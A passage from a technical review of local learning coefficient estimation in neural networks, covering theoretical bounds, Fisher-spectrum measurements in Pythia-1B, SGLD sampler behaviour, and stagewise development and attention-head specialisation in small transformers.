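| 128 | 64 | 7 × 10²¹ | 5.65 | 3 million |
| 1,024 | 512 | 6 × 10⁶¹ | 16 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10¹⁹³ | 50 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million samples, the ceiling for Vaintrob's network is 4.8, which is about 15% below the exact λ and less than a thirteenth of 64.

The true requirement could be much larger than 3 million, because the modes are not independent and λ̂ may stay well below its ceiling. If the original extrapolation had put the limit at 10⁸⁰ samples, dividing the logarithm by 3.4 would reduce it to about 10²⁴, which is still billions of times the 45 trillion training tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The constant in the quadratic law therefore strongly affects the estimate, and an experiment could measure it. A temperature sweep only has to follow λ̂ up to 5.65 and show whether it levels off there.

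One reason to expect λ̂ to level off is that shrinking the input weights reduces prior volume, and this loss outweighs the benefit only until about eleven odd modes matter. Until then, λ̂ can increase with the number of modes. After that, the sampled input weights shrink just enough to keep further modes from mattering, and λ̂ stays near 5.65. The weights shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/46), or about 5% for every tenfold increase in n.

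Vaintrob replied that the correction does not change the fundamental issue, because the free energy still stays below a similar bound until n is very large. The scaling supports a weaker version of the original claim. Since λ is about √H/2 and the number of modes that matter grows as (log n)², n must grow at least as fast as exp(c·H^(1/4)) for some constant c. This is faster than any fixed power of the width, but far slower than the "roughly exponential in model size" growth claimed in the post.

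Gerraty also objected to the claim that the choice of activation function makes little difference. The argument requires λ to keep growing with width, but in a two-layer linear network with few inputs and outputs, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and the data needed to reach the limit need not grow with width either. Gerraty expects something similar for ReLU networks in some cases. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, and added that networks whose activation functions have few terms in their Taylor series also have a low λ.

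Kurumadani's result explains both cases. A linear network with one input and one output has only one term, of degree 1, so λ is 1/2 at any width. If the activation function has few Taylor terms, their degrees rise steeply, and a network of a given width can cover only a few of them. Data requirements therefore grow rapidly with width for some activation functions, but not for all nonlinear networks.

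Vaintrob expects realistic networks to be further from the limit than this example. High-dimensional inputs and non-smooth activation functions make the modes less regular and tend to remove exact singularities. In deep networks, later layers can correct errors from earlier ones, so a parameter setting far from any singularity may have a loss too low to distinguish from zero. These are plausible reasons to doubt that singularities explain λ̂ in large models, but the post does not calculate how large the effects are.

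### Singularities in wide networks

Watanabe uses the same task to argue that singularities still matter in very wide networks. Many theorists expect them to disappear there because an infinitely wide network whose weights barely move from their starting values behaves like a linear model, which has no singularities. Watanabe compares two Bayesian learners that both use a network with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden tanh units. One keeps its input weights fixed at random values and learns only the output weights, while the other learns both. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the observed outputs are pure noise with variance 1, so the correct function is again zero.

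With fixed input weights the model is regular, and its expected error on new data is HN/(2n) to leading order. With trained input weights the model is singular, and Watanabe proves that the leading term of its error is at most

α(M) · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)) / n,

where α(M) depends only on the number of inputs and approaches e/2, about 1.36, as that number grows. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gives errors of 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. The learner with twice as many trainable parameters would have an error about 36 times smaller.

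However, the formula that gives 13,737 is not accurate at this size. Watanabe obtains it by letting H go to infinity in a more exact bound. Evaluating the exact bound for this network gives 170,000, as does Kurumadani's formula. In shopping terms, the budget is a million, 10,000 items are available at price 1, and the remaining 990,000 buys 330,000 items at price 3. Half of the 340,000 items is 170,000. The simpler formula becomes accurate only when Taylor terms of degree well above the number of inputs affect the result. For 100 inputs, that would take more than 10⁸⁰ hidden units, but at 10,000 units only the terms of degree 1 and 3 matter. At this size, the argument establishes roughly a threefold improvement.

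Watanabe's broader conclusion still holds, because the formula for one input and one output is exact. In that case, λ is H/2 with fixed input weights and about √H/2 with trained ones, so the gap grows as the network gets wider. For H = 128, these values are 64 and 5.65, as in the zero-function example. Making a network wide does not by itself remove the effect of its singularities, and the infinite-width limit depends on whether the input weights are trained.

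The theorem does not show that a network trained on a realistic amount of data has reached either value. It assumes that the width is much smaller than n and leaves an error term that vanishes faster than 1/n for a fixed network. Watanabe does not show that this term stays small if the width grows with n, as in the proportional limit.

For fixed input weights, the proof shows what the leading term leaves out. To leading order the error is

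(N/2) · Σ ν_h/(nν_h + 1),

where the ν_h are the eigenvalues of the matrix that records how similar the hidden units' outputs are to one another. This equals HN/(2n) only if n·ν_h is large for every h. With one input, the hidden units' outputs are so alike that most of the ν_h are tiny. In the 128-unit network at a million samples, the ceiling on the number of modes implies an error of at most about 4.8/n with fixed input weights, far below the 64/n of the limit. Training the input weights would bring little benefit at that point. With 100 inputs, the outputs of randomly chosen units are much less alike, and the error with fixed input weights should approach its limiting form far sooner.

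One of Watanabe's results holds for any amount of data and any target. Averaging over the input weights under their prior gives an expected free energy no higher than the average free energy with those weights fixed at random values. The inequality does not give the size of the difference.

### Modular addition without a singularity

If the singularity does not determine the free energy at realistic sample sizes, something else must. Vaintrob's main example comes from networks trained with squared error loss to add whole numbers modulo a prime. These networks are known for grokking, which means they first memorize their training examples and only much later learn to answer new ones correctly.

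In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob describes a mean-field theory of a Bayesian version of this task. Mean-field theories, which come from statistical physics, replace the interactions between many particles (here, the hidden neurons) with their average effect. To leading order, each neuron's input weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution, which can be calculated from the theory. No single neuron has to be precise, because the random errors of many neurons largely cancel. According to Vaintrob, experiments in which the network is trained with added noise, as in SGLD, confirm the theory's predictions.

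The leading term of the free energy is then the number of neurons multiplied by a fixed contribution per neuron. Vaintrob stresses that this contribution is an integral over the whole distribution of weights and need not be rational, whereas λ always is. No small neighbourhood of a singular point dominates the integral. Vaintrob adds that, in an idealized setting, this description holds for any n below some exponential in the number of neurons, so a wide network would need at least that much data to reach the singular regime.

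Measurements of λ̂ in such networks do not yet rule out either explanation. Cullen and colleagues found that λ̂ grows with the number of hidden units in a way that fits their formula for λ, but a fixed contribution from each neuron would produce the same growth. A singularity would produce a plateau in λ̂ as temperature varies, while the mean-field theory gives no reason to expect one. Vaintrob believes that λ̂ does not level off in the regimes of interest, but Cullen and colleagues could not test this because they measured λ̂ only at nβ = 30.

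The explanations may also apply to different parts of the same network. In the later post, Vaintrob suggests that singularities could matter at coarse scales and in a few important variables, such as the Fourier frequencies that a network uses for modular addition. The combined effect of the many other parameters would be larger but less interesting, and researchers would have to account for it before measuring the singularity's contribution.

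## What does the estimate measure in a billion-parameter language model?

If λ̂ has reached λ, it must stay constant as nβ rises further. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues looked for this plateau at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B and did not find one. They also measured how far the standard sampler moves the model's weights and compared the estimates with what each part of the network does.

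Pythia-1B is a transformer with 16 layers. Each layer contains eight attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Ji and colleagues treat each head and each MLP as a component, and estimate its coefficient while holding the rest of the network fixed. A head has 2.1 million parameters and an MLP has 33.6 million, so the 144 components contain about 806 million parameters. The components' coefficients need not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. For example, for the loss (u+v)², the coefficient λ is 1/2 whether u varies alone, v varies alone or both vary together.

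### A circuit found by intervention

Testing whether the estimates reflect a network's internal structure requires knowing that structure from another source. Ji and colleagues chose a task simple enough to make this possible. The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and predicts the closing bracket that matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A short algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack of open brackets, so every intermediate quantity has an exact value to check against.

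The final checkpoint ranks the correct closing bracket above every other token at 59.5% of the 5,475 scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues searched for the circuit, the set of components that carry out the task, without measuring the loss landscape. They removed each component in turn by setting its output to zero (zero-ablation). They also started from an ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of the intact model's preference for the correct bracket. After further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components. Some encode the current token, some update the stack, some read off the required bracket type, and the rest turn that type into a prediction.

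They then checked these roles on new strings. Deleting the 24 dimensions that represent the stack from the outputs of eight early components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random sets of 24 dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

### Keeping the model intact

The loss here is the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Ji and colleagues express each displacement in units of the typical size (root mean square) of the weights in the same matrix at the end of training, so a radius r of 0.1 means random displacements of about a tenth of a typical weight.

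They also define a region in which the model still behaves like the checkpoint. Inside it, the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the loss on the actual tokens changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size. At r = 0.025, in a panel of 33 components, all 256 random displacements stayed inside this region for 99.96% of component–checkpoint pairs. The share fell to 88.5% at r = 0.1 and 52% at r = 0.2.

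Near the checkpoint, the Fisher information matrix determines the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in the soft-rank formula. For an MLP, this matrix has 33.6 million rows and is too large to store. Ji and colleagues repeatedly multiplied it by random vectors, which doesn't require storing it, and used the results to reconstruct the distribution of eigenvalues. Each multiplication is exact, but the reconstructed distribution is approximate because they used only four random starting vectors and stopped after 32 steps for each. With nβ · r² at a million, the estimate for a typical component at the final checkpoint varied by about 1.4% between starting vectors.

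They obtained a spectrum for every component at every checkpoint, 22,176 in total. Given a spectrum, one can use the soft-rank formula to calculate the quadratic part of λ̂ at any temperature without running a sampler.

### No plateau

The quadratic estimate depends on τ = nβ and r only through τr². When τr² is small, the estimate is proportional to it, with a slope equal to half the sum of the curvatures, which Ji and colleagues call the Fisher trace. The table gives medians over components at the final checkpoint. The growth column shows the factor by which the estimate rises for each tenfold increase in τr². This factor would be 10 if the estimate were still proportional to τr², and 1 if it had plateaued.

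| τr² | Estimate as a share of the proportional value | Growth from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.87 | |
| 10³ | 0.58 | 6.7 |
| 10⁴ | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| 10⁵ | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| 10⁶ | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 10⁷ | | 6.7 |
| 10⁸ | | 8.4 |

For τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, the estimate grows roughly as (τr²)^0.6. In the earlier power-law example, curvatures that fall as i^(−1.7) would produce this growth. Growth then speeds up again because most eigenvalues are very small and many of their directions begin to contribute to the estimate. The smallest eigenvalues in the reconstructed spectra are around 10⁻⁹, so a plateau could not begin until τr² was well above 10⁹.

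A typical attention head at the final checkpoint has a Fisher trace of about 0.05. If its spectrum follows the medians in the table, its estimate at τr² = 10⁶ is about 2,000, which is 0.2% of half its parameter count. Its λ could be anywhere from about 2,000 to about a million. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the number of independent constraints that the model's predictions place on a component, if this number is the same at all nearby parameters. Under that condition, finding λ would require distinguishing an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁹ from zero. At r = 0.1, a direction with that curvature reaches 90% of its full weight only when nβ is 900 billion, three times the number of tokens in Pythia's training.

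The tests in deep linear networks succeeded because a gap separated the nonzero curvatures from zero. Pythia-1B has no such gap on this task, so those tests don't justify interpreting its estimate λ̂ as the local learning coefficient λ.

### How much lies beyond curvature?

The soft rank covers only the quadratic part of the loss, and a singular loss such as w⁴ has no quadratic part at its minimum. To measure what the quadratic formula leaves out, Ji and colleagues drew parameters from the Gaussian distribution that a purely quadratic loss would give, evaluated the true divergence at each draw, and computed the resulting correction to λ̂. They did this for the 33 panel components at 28 checkpoints.

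At τr² = 10⁴, the median correction was 0.032% of the estimate, and 90% of corrections were below 0.33%. The correction reached 2.4% in some MLPs, where the approximation behind the calculation was less reliable. Inside the region where the model keeps its behaviour, λ̂ is therefore almost entirely a summary of the Fisher spectrum.

This doesn't rule out singularities in the loss. The correction's share of the estimate grows with nβ. Higher-order terms would matter most in directions with almost no curvature, and those directions are still below the threshold at these settings. The loss is also less quadratic further out. For one early MLP at step 2,000, sampling at r = 0.4 gave an estimate 44% above the quadratic estimate, but those samples had left the region.

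### What the standard sampler does

Most published estimates come from SGLD. To see how far SGLD moves the weights, Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints each, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions. They used the ordinary loss on actual closing brackets. The first row of the table uses the settings from their own sweep over all components. The next two rows use the DevInterp software's settings, with nβ set by Watanabe's rule for 5,475 positions.

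| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending inside the region | Full model's final-checkpoint loss (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 1.77, γ = 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, step size 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 10⁶, step size 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The sampler's noise causes most of this movement. Over 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵, the noise alone shifts each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.04, regardless of the loss. The reported displacements imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude of only about 0.01 to 0.025.

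At the settings in the first row, the chain damages the model so much that it does barely better than guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.83 nats. At nβ = 636 with the smaller step size, the gradient is strong enough that the chain fine-tunes the model on brackets, and the loss falls below its starting value. The estimate is therefore negative in almost every condition, with a median of −172.

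Stronger localization can hold the weights to within 0.05 of their typical size, but this takes a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss has almost no influence on the chain. The chain samples the Gaussian localization term, so a few hundred random displacements would give the same estimate without it. With nβ = 636 and r = 0.05, τr² is 1.6, well within the range where the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace.

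In principle, raising nβ along with γ would keep the samples close and still resolve individual directions. Ji and colleagues tried this on seven components with a sampler that uses exact gradients and rejects some proposed steps to correct for its errors. The sampler gave reliable results at moderate temperatures, but its chains often failed to converge once nβ reached 100,000. At r = 0.05, that value gives a τr² of only 250.

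The same arithmetic applies to the γ of 300 that Chen and Murfet report for Pythia 6.9B, which allows a standard deviation of 0.058 in a flat direction. Their larger step size lets the chains nearly reach that value. Unless the weights of this model are much larger than those of Pythia-1B, these chains also moved many weights by more than the typical size of a weight.

Large displacements can also make an LLC curve look more informative than it is. In the sweep with nβ = 1.77, the full-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss. If every perturbed model has about the same high loss, then λ̂ is nβ times the difference between that loss and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises because training lowers the checkpoint's loss. For strings with four bracket types, this explanation, with the perturbed loss fitted as a constant 9.8 nats, accounts for 92% of the variation over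 all checkpoints, but only 49% from step 2,000 onwards.

The sweep's estimates for single components rose with how accurately a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the network's activations. The median correlation was 0.46 after controlling for the checkpoint's loss, weight size and training step, whereas none of the measurements inside the region tracked this feature. But changes in the estimates and in probe accuracy from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the sweep could not show when the feature formed.

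### Do the estimates follow what components do?

Ji and colleagues measure a component's causal effect as the divergence between the model's predictions with and without that component. The table below shows how well changes in three quantities between neighbouring checkpoints track changes in this effect. The entries are median partial rank correlations that control for the checkpoint's loss, weight size and training step. The last two rows also control for the Fisher trace.

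| Quantity | All 144 components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Against the median component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Soft rank at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace, which λ̂ measures at small τr², tracks that component's own effect no better than it tracks the median component's effect. It therefore indicates when the model as a whole is changing better than it indicates which part is changing. The trace still carries some component-specific information, since for 82% of components it matches the component's own effect better than it typically matches another component's.

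The soft rank at large τr² is closer to what λ is supposed to be, a count of constrained directions. It is more specific to each component but hardly follows the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly because its output gets stronger along directions that the data already constrain. This increases the curvatures along those directions but not the number of constrained directions.

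They give a one-parameter example in which a model predicts a mean of sθ and the trained value of θ is 1. The local learning coefficient λ is then 1/2 for every positive s, while the effect of setting θ to zero is s²/2. Even if we knew λ exactly, we could not tell from it whether the parameter matters a great deal or hardly at all, and a larger sample would not change this.

The near-perfect correlations in the last row are not very surprising, because the sensitivity measures how the predictions respond to slightly scaling a component's output, and ablation scales the same output to zero. When the controls include the sensitivity, the Fisher trace's correlation with the causal effect is only 0.07.

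At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also compared how λ̂ and ablation rank the components. They sampled at nβ = 1,000 and r = 0.1 with a method that passed their convergence checks. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among MLPs and 0.51 among heads. Since τr² is only 10 at these settings, the estimates rank the components in almost the same order as the Fisher trace does (rank correlation 0.997).

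For brackets in natural text, the correlation between λ̂ and ablation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. The natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, and the circuit search had used artificial strings. The estimates also depended on the choice of units, although λ itself does not. When every weight had the same absolute displacement instead of one proportional to its typical size, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

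The choice of units can even reverse a trend over training. The Fisher trace of the MLP in the third layer falls from 2.8 at initialization to 0.51 at the end when measured in units of the final weights. It rises from 0.13 to 0.51 when measured in units of the weights at each checkpoint, because the weights grow. Ji and colleagues prefer units of the final weights, in which a given displacement is the same change in weights at every checkpoint.

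A component's estimate can also change because other parts of the network change. To separate the causes, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that take some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. The Fisher trace of most components rises late in training, and they traced essentially all of this rise to changes in the layers that supply the component's input. Changes in the component's own weights would typically have lowered the Fisher trace.

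Measuring one component at a time also misses redundancy. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads of the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 (a difference in log-odds), while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but only 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. A measure of how strongly one component changes the network's response to another did somewhat better. It had a correlation with the non-additive part of joint ablations of about 0.15 for circuit pairs and 0.05 for control pairs.

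Ji and colleagues list their main limits as one model, one artificial task, one batch of inputs and one choice of units. A second batch of strings gave almost identical trajectories for the 33 panel components, so chance differences between inputs are not a serious concern. The restriction to brackets is more important, especially for the conclusions about circuits. It weakens the finding that there is no plateau less, because natural text contains patterns of many more kinds and frequencies, which would probably spread the curvatures out further.

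### Modes and the effective distribution

Chen and Murfet approach the same question through the data. They arrange the probabilities of text in a table with a column for each possible context and a row for each possible continuation. A singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode pairs a weighted set of contexts with a weighted set of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

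In the simplest case, a context always has the same continuation, and that continuation never follows any other context. The pair is then a mode by itself, and its singular value is the square root of its probability. A pair with a probability of one in a million has a singular value of 0.001.

Real modes are usually broader. In a sample of the Pile, the text collection EleutherAI used to train Pythia, one strong mode links the token "to" with contexts such as "in order", "in response" and "were subjected". Another links a closing bracket with contexts such as an opening bracket followed by "ii" or "v".

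Discarding all modes weaker than some cutoff leaves a simplified description of text. The effective distribution is the distribution closest to the true one, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those the remaining modes can express. Chen and Murfet ask how much λ̂ would change if the estimator used text from this distribution instead of real text.

Their theorem compares two SGLD chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same random noise, one for each kind of text. It assumes that, everywhere the chains go, switching distributions changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. Let M be a bound on the curvature and Q a bound on the slope of the loss. If nβ · M is below γ and the step size is constant and small enough, then for large samples the two estimates very probably differ by less than

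nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ · B,

apart from terms that can be as small as one likes. With the Pythia 6.9B settings, a slope of at most 10 and a curvature of at most 20, this is 10A + 20B. The estimates would then agree to within 1 if, for example, A were 0.05 and B were 0.025.

Nobody has measured A and B in a language model, so for now the theorem establishes only that if the weak modes barely affect the loss and its gradient, they barely affect λ̂. Chen and Murfet argue informally that this premise holds because a network can memorize only so many rare pairs and tends to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, so patterns it is not ready to learn should produce little gradient. They also acknowledge that the proof needs large minibatches, whereas SGLD normally uses small ones.

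Because nβ multiplies both terms, keeping the bound fixed at a higher nβ requires smaller A and B, and therefore a cutoff that retains weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature acts as a resolution setting. This is an interpretation of the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on a difference and so does not prove that weaker modes start to matter when nβ rises.

A commenter in an online discussion suggested to Vaintrob that this was the kind of effective theory singular learning theory needs. Vaintrob liked the paper but disagreed, because it simplifies the training signal and then studies the geometry of the resulting loss as before. Vaintrob wants a theory of how a network's many parameters behave together at a finite temperature. The network that learns the zero function illustrates the difference, because its target contains no weak patterns to discard, yet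 λ̂ still depends strongly on the temperature.

### Are the two accounts compatible?

The accounts are compatible, but they simplify different things. Chen and Murfet remove weak patterns from the data, while the soft rank used by Ji and colleagues gives little weight to parameter directions with low curvature. Weak patterns should often correspond to these directions. Because the loss is an average over contexts, a direction that affects predictions only in contexts with total probability p has curvature proportional to p. Directions that serve rare patterns therefore have low curvature and count only when nβ is high. If text contains patterns of every frequency, the curvature spectrum should have no gap, but bracket strings are too simple to test this explanation.

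The measurements in Pythia-1B support the idea of temperature as resolution better than the theorem does. Where the theorem applies, every curvature is below the soft-rank threshold. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is then between half and all of its proportional value, so raising nβ mainly rescales it. Shallower directions gain weight relative to steep ones only when the steep ones pass the threshold, as they do in the upper part of the range that Ji and colleagues cover, where the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

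The distance that SGLD chains travel is a more serious difficulty, because the bounds A, B, M and Q have to hold everywhere the chains go. If the chains move weights by several times their typical size, the bounds must also hold for badly damaged models, and the argument about which patterns a trained network is ready to learn does not apply to those. The premise is more plausible for chains that stay close to the checkpoint, but at the usual values of nβ such chains measure little more than the Fisher trace.

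The negative estimates at nβ = 636 are also relevant to Chen and Murfet's suggestion that a checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the effective loss. On bracket strings, the chains quickly reached a lower loss than the checkpoint's, so the checkpoint was not close to a minimum of the loss on those strings. But Pythia's developers trained it on ordinary text, where an opening bracket is often the better guess, and a model can easily improve on a task it wasn't trained for. A fair test would be to run the same chains on text from the Pile and check whether the loss still falls.

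## What have measurements across checkpoints found?

Researchers who estimate LLCs in language models mostly accept that the absolute values are probably wrong. They argue that the estimates are still useful if their bias is about the same at every checkpoint of a training run, because a rise or fall in λ̂ then reflects a real change in the network. If they are right, λ̂ should change when the network's internal structure changes. To justify the extra computation, it should also reveal something that quantities requiring less compute, such as the loss, do not.

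### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ̂ through the training of two models. One is an attention-only language model with two layers, eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion tokens, or roughly 1,500 per parameter. The other is a transformer with 51,717 parameters that learns to do linear regression. Each input contains up to eight noisy examples of a linear rule that changes from one input to the next, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier examples in the same input (in-context learning).

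The estimates for the language model used 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with step size 0.001, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. Those for the regression model used 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 steps discarded, step size 0.0003, γ = 13.3 and nβ = 66.7. Every checkpoint received the same sequence of random noise, which makes the curve of λ̂ smoother. Estimating λ̂ across the language model's training took about 200 GPU-hours, while the training took about six.

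Hoogland and colleagues then divided training into stages using only the λ̂ curve. After lightly smoothing the curve, they computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step and placed a boundary wherever it was flat. The slope passes through zero at a peak or trough, but it may never reach zero where the curve pauses and then continues in the same direction, so they also accepted points where the slope was within a chosen tolerance of zero. Four of the eight boundaries are pauses of this kind. They acknowledge that the result depends on the tolerance, the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the logarithmic scale.

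After fixing the boundaries, they looked for changes in behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage. In the first stage (LM1), the language model learned which token tends to follow which, and came within 0.3 nats of the best possible prediction from the current token alone. In LM2, it began to use the position of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Over LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Predictions late in a text then improved relative to those near its start.

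In LR1, the regression model learned to predict zero, the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. In LR2, it learned to infer the rule from the examples. In LR3 and LR4, it became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalization layers shrank towards zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either model.

The stages replicate well. In five training runs of each model with different random seeds, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, although the last language stage split in two in three of the runs. A one-layer language model learned token pairs, began to use position and improved on common sequences at step 900, when the two-layer model did. But its λ̂ fell between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's rose, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

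### How much of the curve comes from the loss?

As in Pythia-1B, λ̂ can rise simply because training lowers the checkpoint's loss while the sampled networks stay equally bad. The rise is then nβ times the drop in loss. The published changes in loss and λ̂ allow us to calculate this rise for each stage and compare it with the actual change:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | Change in λ̂ if the sampled networks' loss stayed constant |
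|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | +50.6 |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +26.5 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | +3.9 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +8.7 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +7.4 |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | +21.3 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +147 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | +4.7 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | +3.3 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +1.9 |

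In LM4, LR1 and LR2, the last two columns agree to within about 1%. These stages include those in which each model acquired in-context learning, the clearest structural event in either run. The size of the rise in λ̂ there gives no information beyond the loss. In the regression model, provided λ̂ was not negative at the start, the agreement also means that the networks sampled at the end of LR2 were about as bad as the untrained network, or worse. The chains had undone most of what the model had learned, as they did in Pythia-1B.

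In the three stages where λ̂ fell, the checkpoint's loss fell too, which by itself would have raised λ̂. The average loss of the sampled networks must therefore have fallen even more. In LR4 it dropped by about 0.71, roughly 14 times the checkpoint's own improvement. So the network became much more tolerant of random changes to its weights, and the loss curve barely shows it. The falls in λ̂ in LR3 and LR4 are well above the sampling noise. Repeating the regression estimates with different random seeds gave an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is more than the whole change in LR5.

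Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking normalization weights explain part of the fall. These weights multiply the values passed to the next layer. If one of them is zero, some of the parameters that act on its output no longer affect the loss, so λ is lower. They note that this argument requires the weights to become exactly zero in the limit. A weight that is merely small leaves those parameters with a small positive curvature, which adds as much to λ as a large curvature would but adds very little to λ̂ at a moderate temperature. The fall in λ̂ is therefore easier to explain as a change at the scale the sampler explores than as a change in λ. They have no explanation for the smaller dip in LM3 beyond a possible interaction between heads.

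The theory does not predict these falls either. The stage division rests on an analogy with Bayesian learning, where more data moves the posterior to regions with lower loss and higher λ. A move to lower λ at equal loss would also reduce the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled in the higher-λ region first. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full account of the decreases as an open problem. They also find it surprising that the estimator works at all far from a minimum, and suggest that it may be measuring the LLC of another potential that has a critical point at the checkpoint. Their training loss is not a proper log-likelihood, because it averages over overlapping stretches of the same text. In the regression model, a version that avoids this problem put the checkpoints they tested in the same order, and its value was noticeably different only at the last one.

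They compared λ̂ with the Hessian only in the regression model. The Hessian's trace (the sum of all the curvatures) and largest eigenvalues revealed just one of the four stage boundaries. They also plotted the total size of the weights beside the λ̂ curve, but used only λ̂ to define the stages.

### Telling attention heads apart

An estimate for a whole model cannot show which part has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues define two narrower versions of the LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) and apply them to the same kind of two-layer language model. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component's parameters vary. The data-refined LLC replaces the training text with another distribution, such as computer code. The estimator barely changes, since SGLD updates only the chosen weights or computes the loss on the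 chosen text.

This design removes the most serious problem with the whole-model curve. At any one checkpoint, every head's estimate subtracts the same loss, so two heads can differ only in how much random changes to them raise the loss. The upward trend that the heads share may still come from the falling loss.

Wang and colleagues first sorted the 16 heads into types without using λ̂. Two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token and two are induction heads. The remaining 11 are "multigram" heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. To find out what each head does, they replaced its output with its average output and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most.

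They then grouped the heads' λ̂ curves over training using K-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar curves, and the groups matched the types. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates had memorized more sequences, while those with lower estimates followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. We would expect this if λ̂ measures how much information a head holds. The evidence comes from only 16 heads, although Wang and colleagues report consistent results for other random initializations.

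Wang and colleagues used the data-refined estimates to make more specific predictions. Repeated names and syntax are common in code, so they expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on ordinary text, and heads that had memorized English phrases to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text but different estimates on code. Removing the head with the higher estimate on code did the most harm to patterns involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with that head specializing in code. The curves for code also indicated that this head formed several thousand steps after the other one, and ablations supported that timing.

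Wang and colleagues also computed λ̂ on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. Around LM3, estimates on this text began to fall relative to those on real text, including in first-layer heads that seemed to be multigram heads throughout training. The researchers guessed that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer. They tested this by corrupting only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to one bracket-matching head. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on brackets that were not nested. The estimates led to a hypothesis that an independent intervention then supported, which is stronger evidence than a match found afterwards.

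These measurements lack a theoretical guarantee. The data-refined LLC is defined only at weights where no small change would lower the loss on the new text. A model trained on general text can usually improve on code with a little more training, so this condition will often fail. Wang and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee their values in transformers are accurate, but that they have reason to believe heads with higher estimates also have higher true LLCs. Tests in models with known LLCs give this some support, but nobody knows the true LLC of any transformer head. The matches with head types show that the order of the estimates is meaningful, but not that it is the order of the true LLCs.

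Wang and colleagues also made the most thorough comparison with alternatives:

| Quantity | Result in the two-layer language model |
|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Detects the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but not LM2–LM3. Partly separates the types of head. Noisy, and hard to interpret on code. |
| Trace of the Fisher information matrix | Similar to the Hessian trace but noisier. Measured only for the whole model. |
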